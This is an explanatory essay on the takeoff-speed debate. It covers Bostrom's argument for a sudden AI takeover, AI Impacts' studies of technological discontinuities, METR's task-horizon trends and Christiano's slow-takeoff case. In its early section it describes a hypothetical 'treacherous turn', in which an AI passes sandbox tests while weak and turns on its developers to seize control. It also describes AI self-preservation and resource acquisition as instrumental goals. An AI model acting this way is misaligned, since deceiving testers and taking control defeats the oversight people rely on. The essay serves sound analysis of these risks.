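# How early objections to a sudden AI takeover returned in the slow-takeoff and AI-services arguments of 2018 and 2019

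## The 2014 argument for a sudden AI takeover and the three objections to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, or a small group that controls one, gains lasting control of the world. People who take the possibility seriously disagree about how suddenly it could happen. Some expect a single research project to build a machine of roughly human ability, which then improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up or intervene. Others expect AI to improve over years in many places at once, with no project getting far enough ahead to take over.

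The argument for a sudden takeover goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), gave the argument the form that later critics answered. Their objections returned in 2018 and 2019, much more fully worked out, mainly in the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology. The debate was largely among acquaintances. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Christiano and Drexler, along with the economist Robin Hanson, who had been attacking the argument since 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had defended it against Hanson.

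### From a human-level machine to a single ruler

In Bostrom's definition, the takeoff begins when a machine reaches the general intellectual ability of an ordinary adult in a rich country who has the usual software and sources of information. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. How long the takeoff lasts is a separate question from how soon it begins. AI could take a century to reach human level and then reach strong superintelligence in a week.

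During the takeoff, the machine may reach a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. Until then, its developers, and outside researchers whose results they can use, do most of the work of improving it. After the crossover, the machine does most of that work itself, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. This is a case of recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Bostrom describes this process within a single system, but it could also happen across a whole industry, with each firm's tools helping the others. Much of the later dispute is about which of the two to expect.

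Ordinary organisations are far below the crossover. In *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) supposes that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff search for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working time, so the company saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback this weak takes a very long time to have a noticeable effect.

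If growth after the crossover is steep enough, the leading project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. In a takeoff of hours or days, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second one began. For longer takeoffs, Bostrom looks at twentieth-century arms and space races. The second country trailed the first by about one month in human spaceflight, 49 months in building the atomic bomb, and 60 months in building missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

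Bostrom then works through a case in which an ordinary lead is enough. The takeoff lasts twelve months, nine to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The two projects' takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. The example works only if the follower learns little from the leader, and Bostrom grants that imitation normally helps those behind. He answers that a follower can fall so far back that it no longer understands what it would have to copy, and that a strong enough leader could prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals.

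Christiano accepted part of this at the time. Commenting on the reading group's next session (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), he agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. Much of the disagreement about power was therefore already about how fast AI capabilities would change.

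A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts even a democratic world republic as one, and thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A project with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world. Bostrom expects an AI to hold back less. People seldom stake everything on a gamble, conspirators have to fear one another, and conquest is ruinously expensive. A machine's goals might include no such caution, and a big enough technological lead would make conquest less expensive. Bostrom acknowledges that an AI would escape the conspirators' problem only if it were a single unified agent. He relies on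 the same assumption when he writes that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would find it easier to keep long-range plans secret.

After that, the winner's goals determine the outcome. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and that a wide range of final goals would give a machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. He also argues that testing may not catch a badly chosen goal, because an AI could behave well while weak and turn on its developers once it is strong enough to win. He calls this the treacherous turn. In the book's illustration, which also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the public concludes from years of experience with driverless cars and military robots that smarter AI is safer AI. A promising new system then passes every test in a sandbox, a sealed-off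 environment for trials, and the researchers let it out. Passing those tests is weak evidence of safety, because a machine that was waiting until it was strong enough would pass them too.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Whether any of this could happen quickly depends on how steeply the machine's ability climbs. Bostrom writes the relation as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

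Optimisation power (O) is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is how little the system responds to a given amount of effort. The system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms, and nobody reading the book could put real numbers into it. Readers can still use it to see which assumptions about O and R produce which growth curve.

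Suppose first that effort (O) and difficulty (R) are both constant, as when a team of fixed size works on a problem that gets neither easier nor harder. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every month, from a starting level of I₀: I = I₀ + (O/R)t.

In Bostrom's simplest case, a machine past the crossover does all the work itself, its effort equals its intelligence (O = I), and difficulty stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = I/k, so I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69k.

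Exponential growth can be slow, though, as it is in a savings account. The speed depends on k, which the formula does not specify. Bostrom thinks the doubling time might be seconds if growth runs at the speed of electronics, and longer if it has to wait for new computers or factories. If k is thirty years, the same equation describes a takeoff that lasts for generations.

In his more dramatic example, difficulty falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I). Before the crossover, a constant outside effort c doubles the system's ability every 18 months, which he considers roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Once the machine adds its own effort, the rate becomes (c + I) × I. Counting from the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, ability has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom says that physical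 limits would break the pattern at that point if nothing else did sooner, and he offers the curve only as an illustration. The result is very sensitive to the assumption about difficulty. If improvement instead got harder in proportion to intelligence, the growing effort and difficulty would cancel out, and a machine doing all its own research would improve at a constant rate.

The case for speed therefore depends on difficulty being low around human level, and Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be. One missing insight might hold AI back for years, and finding it would then make the system leap from well below human ability to well above it. Progress might also look slower than it is, because people think of a village idiot and Einstein as far apart, when in Yudkowsky's view they are neighbouring points on a much longer scale. Hardware might be cheap to add, so that a system that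 ran on one personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Finally, a machine with a ten-year-old's reading comprehension and a computer's reading speed might get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

The last two reasons assume that an easy gain is still unused when the machine reaches human level. A participant in Grace's reading group asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before then. Developers of large language models have since trained them on enormous quantities of internet text from the start, when the models were far below human level at most things.

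Bostrom's argument is stronger for the other half of the fraction, the effort applied to improving the system. He expects this effort to rise well before the crossover, because a system that reaches human level will attract money and researchers, but he does not say by how much it will rise.

### Three speeds and a verdict

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves people no time to do anything they have not prepared in advance. A moderate one lasts months or years, which is enough time to use existing institutions but hardly enough to build new ones. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, during which governments could negotiate treaties and researchers could try one safety method after another.

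Bostrom concedes that the historical base rate for a fast or moderate transition is zero, since the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took far longer. He still writes near the start of the chapter that a takeoff, if it comes, "will likely be explosive". He concludes more cautiously that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, but that he cannot rule out a slow one.

These cut-offs never became standard. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, counted anything from days to months as fast and anything from years to decades as slow. Later writers stopped defining a fast takeoff by its length and used the term for one in which the strongest system arrives before weaker ones have transformed the world. In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the growth of world output. Such a takeoff may last only a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Two people could therefore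 agree on the number of years and still be on opposite sides of the debate over fast and slow takeoff.

### The 2008 debate and the three objections

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated much of this in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for what Hanson calls a local explosion, in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world in a short time. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another, keep the results to itself, and emerge able to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.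 Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own further work. He thought that this, together with the way advantages accumulate, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. The two were still debating the question in person in 2011.

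Three objections to Bostrom's argument recur in the later literature. One is that progress would be continuous. Before any machine could take over the world, there would be another nearly as capable, and others before that. The strongest system would then arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed, among people with some practice in dealing with them.

Another objection is that the capability would be spread across many developers, because software improves through countless small innovations that firms sell, copy and build on. If a feedback loop helps a project's rivals about as much as the project itself, the project's lead won't grow.

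The remaining objection is that advanced AI may not be a unitary agent, a single system that pursues its own goals across many tasks and over long periods. If developers instead build many systems for particular tasks, there may be no dominant system whose goals could determine the outcome.

Doubts of the first two kinds were in print within a year or so of the book. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a friendly review, Miles Brundage (2015) argued that Bostrom had refuted the view that people could go on ignoring the risks. But he also thought that the book "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid explosion and takeover, and he pointed to researchers who remained unconvinced. He quoted Hanson's 2014 complaint that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, with "no one place to improve it". On the crossover, he cited Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that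 funding drives a technology's rate of progress. He also cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's worry that exponentially growing complexity might limit machine intelligence, as it does human intelligence. Such a limit would apply to every project's machines, so it has less bearing on whether one project could leave the others behind.

Brundage thought that settling such disagreements would require rigorous accounts of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it, and that the field had no consensus on either. In his review, he summarised Bostrom's claims about the goals of a superintelligent agent and found the case for designing those goals with great care persuasive, but he did not raise the objection that advanced AI might not have to be an agent with final goals. Bostrom had spent a few pages on that possibility, which he called tool AI.

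## What the history of technology says about sudden jumps

The claim that AI progress would be continuous is partly a claim about how technologies usually improve, which can be tested against history. Two of the doubts that Brundage collected were also empirical, though neither was yet about jumps. If funding does as little for progress as Grace's 2014 reading-group notes suggested, the rush of money and researchers that Bostrom expected when AI reached about human level might change less than he thought. But Grace had found only a lack of evidence that funding has an effect, which is weak evidence against one. The atomic bomb, one of the most abrupt advances on record, also came with an enormous increase in spending.

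The wall of complexity that Bengio worried about would limit how far a takeoff could go, but progress could still be abrupt until it reached the wall, and the wall could be far above human ability. Disputing the suddenness itself required evidence about the pace of progress, which Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a small research project, collected over the next five years.

### How to size a jump

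AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, meaning advances that put some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measured each one by how many years the old trend would have taken to produce the same improvement.

Suppose a measure has doubled every year and then rises 32-fold in a single year. That is five doublings, so the old trend would have needed five years. One of those years passed anyway, which leaves a discontinuity of four years. For any measure that doubles every T years:

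Size of jump = T × log₂(new value / old value) − years elapsed

Some trends add a fixed amount each year instead. In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

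Counting in years makes it possible to compare a pyramid with a telegraph cable, but the result depends on how steep the old trend was. The 32-fold rise that counts as four years on a measure that doubles annually would count as 99 years on one that doubles every two decades. Someone also has to judge, before calculating the years, whether past progress was linear, exponential or some other shape.

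### The 2018 review

Grace complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (February 2018) that years of argument about an AI takeover had changed few minds. She had started a written collection of reasons to expect a discontinuity near human-level AI and asked readers to send any she had missed. She thought someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely.

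AI Impacts' collection *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the base rate of sudden jumps in technology. Jumps of more than about ten years' progress seemed rare on measures that people naturally care about. AI Impacts had verified around five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely cases. Anyone who expected a jump in AI therefore needed a reason to think AI was unusual. AI Impacts considered about a dozen such reasons and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

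One of them is close to Bostrom's suggestion that a single missing insight might be holding AI back. If intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, discovering it could bring most of the remaining progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, but jumps are still rare. It would have changed its view if it had found both that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The review also allowed that deep learning might already be the algorithm. In that case the missing ingredient would be hardware, which people usually expect to arrive gradually.

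Another argument for a sudden jump is that once a developer has built one human-level system, it can run huge numbers of copies, so the amount of machine intelligence in the world might leap. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused. A new audio player can also spread to millions of computers overnight, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened, but AI Impacts could not see how it would cause one. This reply holds only if slightly worse AI systems are already in wide use when the new one appears, and the two sides disagree about whether they would be.

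The "starting high" argument is that some measures begin at a large value, so the first human-level AI might also be enormously useful from the start. Aeroplane width, for example, began at about 40 feet rather than growing from the width of an atom. AI Impacts answered that the examples people can think of are all unimportant. It argued that a new trait valuable enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that such jumps are rare. It conceded that it might not have looked properly at very broad measures.

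The argument that uneven skills could cause sudden jumps is harder to dismiss. A machine can replace a driver only when it is good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might improve suddenly when it takes over. AI Impacts replied that people and machines usually share a job before the machine takes it over, as when a human driver follows a computer's directions. It granted that some abilities can't be shared this way, such as a computer's speed, which a human driver can't use. Bostrom's machine that reads a library in weeks is another example, because a machine that reads fast but understands poorly is not much help to a person who reads slowly but understands well.

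The argument most relevant to takeover is that AI might improve smoothly and still gain the ability to take over the world all at once, just as boats might improve smoothly for centuries until one day one can reach the next island. AI Impacts answered by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would anticipate this and spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons fit this account, because they were vastly more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same effect.

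The reply has two weaknesses. It depends on manufacturers being able to speed up progress by spending more, and Grace had found little evidence for that in 2014. Its measure, value for money, is also the wrong one for a contest of power, because a nuclear bomb that costs as much as the conventional explosives it replaces still lets one aircraft destroy a city.

The review also includes short answers to two arguments that later became central, one based on the gap between humans and chimpanzees and the other on AI speeding up AI research. At least one reader of the forum copy of Grace's post said they had shifted strongly towards expecting a continuous takeoff, though "from a position of ignorance".

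### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

By April 2020, AI Impacts had studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, in 20 of the trends, and traced them to 63 events. Many of the jumps were in trends so short or noisy that a surprising data point meant little, so AI Impacts classed as "robust" only those that clearly broke with a well-formed trend. Ten events caused a robust jump of more than a century's progress.

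| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
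| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". Many early suggestions had turned out not to be jumps, and she had read too much into that. Her team later found jumps in places where it wasn't particularly looking for them. On average, a trend had one large robust jump per thousand years, which implies roughly a 1% chance in any given decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

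AI Impacts picked technologies that looked likely to have jumped, and it asked the public for more examples. Discover magazine reported that the project was offering between $50 and $500 for a strong one. Because this selection favored jumps, AI Impacts treats its main figure, that 32% of the trends had a large robust jump, as at best an upper limit on how common such jumps are in technology generally.

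A commenter on the forum post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to historians of technology who choose the measure and the time window to suit a story, and who then explain away famous jumps such as the atomic bomb. The choice of measure does matter, since the bomb was a 7,000-year jump in explosive power by weight but no clear jump in cost. The shape of the trend matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

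Some patterns in the data support the continuity objection. Jumps were most common in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of that kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon that Germany used to frighten Parisians. Grace suspected that such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. AI developers, by contrast, have been working hard to make their systems more capable.

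The Atlantic crossings are less reassuring. Early aeroplanes got faster year by year, but none affected the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles later caused another jump by overtaking aeroplanes. These jumps are real examples of the boat and island analogy. People who watched only the crossing record would have had no warning, but Grace pointed out that somebody watching the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the second jump.

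Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow. A trend can also speed up without a clear jump. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards, but no single data point stood clearly above the rest.

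Only two of the trends were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress, and the most visible departure from the trend, in 2008, was about four years. AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose 2012 contest win helped start the deep-learning boom, was a few years ahead of a trend that had only two years of earlier data.

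### The length of task an AI can finish

A longer AI trend became available in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024.

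The pace has since picked up. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months) and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

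By AI Impacts' formula, these numbers put AI about 15 months ahead of its earlier trend. The rise from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 32-fold, or five doublings. It took 20 months, compared with 35 at the old pace. The estimate is rough because the task set changed, and the lead built up over many releases.

Single steps were smaller. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one that surprised her. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. That is a jump of roughly six months against the seven-month trend. The estimate for the newer model was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would make the jump just under two years, and AI Impacts recorded only jumps of ten years or more. In January, Cotra's median forecast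 for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but by March that seemed to her much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast, though it was measured on harder tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

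Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which had a horizon of about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from measuring progress by task length. The rapid growth since then can't, because it came at task lengths above 30 minutes.

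The trend has not hit Bengio's wall either. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, reports no evidence that the growth is slowing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to about tenfold growth a year.

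Progress looks less dramatic on measures closer to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns of such a gap because, unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained and easy to score. This fits the older pattern in which measures of a single feature change more abruptly than measures of overall usefulness.

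### A steep trend without a jump

AI progress since 2019 has therefore been continuous by AI Impacts' standard. But that standard is very easy to meet on a trend this steep. If a measure doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000. To count as discontinuous, a model released in March 2025 would have had to jump from 50-minute tasks to tasks that take a person 60 years of full-time work. A jump from 50 minutes to a full working year would have been astonishing, but it would still have been less than ten years of progress.

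Continuity in this sense is also compatible with the takeoff that Bostrom feared. His equations produce smooth curves, including the one that goes to infinity at 18 months. AI Impacts noted in 2018 that a feedback loop in AI research would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one to people living through it. Naval ships are a historical example of a smooth curve heading for infinity. The hyperbola that removes the jumps in their size predicts arbitrarily large ships in the late 1860s. Instead, about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

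METR's data don't yet favour a curve of that kind. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Later estimates put the doubling time at 89 days and then 110, which looks more like a single change of pace around 2024 than growth that keeps speeding up, although the two estimates come from different tasks. Another measure gives some evidence of further acceleration. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

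A steep trend without jumps supports the claim that a slightly weaker system will precede any very powerful one. It gives less support to the hope that people will have had time to get used to the weaker system. When horizons double every seven months, the model that could handle tasks half as long is seven months old. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, it is less than four months old. Faster doubling also leaves a developer one year behind the leader with a horizon a tenth as long as the leader's, instead of about a third.

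## Paul Christiano's 2018 case for a slow takeoff

If AI improves without jumps, weaker systems will come before stronger ones, but that leaves open how much the weaker systems will change the world before the stronger ones arrive. Christiano took up that question in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay he published in February 2018, the same month as Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?*. He agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that AI would at some point change the world extremely fast, and disagreed with them mainly about the years before that point. He thought believers in a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then.

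### A slightly worse system with almost as much effect

Christiano argues from two premises. First, before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build. Second, the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one would. If both premises hold at every level of ability, the effects of AI build up over a series of systems instead of arriving all at once with a single system.

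The premise about effects is much easier to doubt. An aeroplane that can't quite leave the ground is only slightly worse than one that can, but it is useless for air travel. Christiano still thought the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

He also argued on economic grounds that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would then have had six months of absurd profits. The same applies to weapons, since a rival could have spent less money sooner and gained a fairly large military advantage. This reasoning assumes that investors can tell which kind of AI is worth funding, and that half the money buys something reasonably close to the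 more powerful AI.

Most of the essay deals with reasons AI might be an exception. Christiano answered the argument from recursive improvement by saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before one that is great at it, so research would speed up in stages. Some people expect a leap when AI becomes quick to deploy, but he thought systems that take an intermediate time to deploy would come in between. Others expect a leap when a machine replaces the last person in some process, because they see that person as a bottleneck. He answered that by then the person would be adding only modestly to the output.

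Christiano also replied to the argument from universality, that a system may have to cross some threshold before it can keep learning without limit, as humans did and chimpanzees didn't. He answered that if crossing the threshold is so valuable, designers will give up speed and money to cross it as early as they can, while their systems are still weak in other ways.

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander 2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

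### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise any growing economy would meet the definition, because a year in which output doubles always falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles. One early reader did think the definition was true of everything.

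Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output was doubling roughly every 25 years when Alexander wrote, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern economic history. Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Christiano summed up his view by saying that a slower takeoff means faster progress. If two worlds get superintelligent AI in the same year, weaker AI will already have been speeding up the economy for several years in the slow-takeoff world, but will hardly have begun to in the fast-takeoff world. The slow-takeoff world will therefore have changed more on any date before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so they would also expect AI's large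 effects to come later, measured from the present. Christiano's slogan is correct only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both worlds.

A later forum post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that people predictably hear "slow takeoff" as a forecast that AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander makes a similar point about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Alexander writes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. Christiano warned that unprepared governments and researchers could easily fail to cope with a slow takeoff.

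To check the definition against the past, one can look for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent cases, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but records for that period are sparse.

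These ancient figures are little better than guesses, and Christiano expected later revisions to make them less extreme. Still, they make it harder to claim that takeoffs are always slow. People who expect gradual change often compare AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but the available estimates suggest that the agricultural revolution was fast in Christiano's sense.

### What Christiano kept of Hanson's view

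Hanson had argued in 2008 that AI would arrive as industry did, through many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. According to Alexander, Christiano took over the defence of gradual change from Hanson. Christiano kept the comparison with economic history and the idea that weaker but useful systems would come before any overwhelmingly powerful one.

Christiano set aside most of Hanson's other arguments. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be uploads, meaning computer emulations of particular human brains, and the progress of machine learning has made that look less likely. Hanson also held that minds have many messy parts. Christiano wrote in 2018 that such claims were irrelevant to his own conclusion, that he disagreed with many of them, and that they distracted people from the best part of the case. He also expected everything to happen much faster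 than Hanson did. Kokotajlo (2020) writes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that Christiano thinks of a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

This made the objection harder to refute. A discovery that intelligence depends on one simple principle would refute much of Hanson's case, but not Christiano's, as long as weak or inefficient uses of the principle were already valuable. But Christiano could no longer use Hanson's reasons for thinking that one project can't outgrow the rest of the world, and a slow takeoff by his definition could still end with a single winner.

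### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. In AI Impacts' version, humans are vastly more successful than other hominids in some ways, although little evolutionary time separates them, so some evolutionary change seems to have suddenly brought large benefits.

Alexander estimates that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Humans and chimpanzees are about seven million years apart, out of some 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the time since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, taken as the start of AI, is about one year. If a chimpanzee-level AI can't double the economy, and human-level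 AI follows a year later, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Alexander calls the comparison very forced, and it can only illustrate the worry.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for usefulness. Succeeding as a chimpanzee has little to do with designing technology, doing science or passing on a growing culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at those things, but evolution was not selecting for those abilities. In general, he argued, evolution changes a species gradually in the respects it selects for and can change it abruptly in others. AI developers will select directly for usefulness, so they will adopt any simple change that makes a system much more useful as soon as they can find it.

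Alexander compares evolution to a company that has forgotten to set up a sales department. The company designs better and better products but sells almost none until the chief executive notices, and then sales go from near zero to millions. A company that cares about profit doesn't miss such an easy gain for years. The historical record fits this reasoning fairly well, since AI Impacts found jumps most often in features that were not a product's main purpose.

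A reader asked Christiano whether his reply also covered the gap between an average person and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size. Christiano thought it did, but less well, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that we can still learn something from the comparison about what is possible. Natural selection shaped human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded that there must be fairly small changes to a chimpanzee-like design that add ability in a huge number of fields at once. He granted that designers who aim at general ability would see a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced. But he thought Christiano had shown only that AI might avoid such a leap, and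 had then gone back to treating smooth progress as the default.

Christiano's reply makes the chimpanzee comparison weak evidence for a leap, but it can't prove that AI will become steadily more useful just because developers aim for that.

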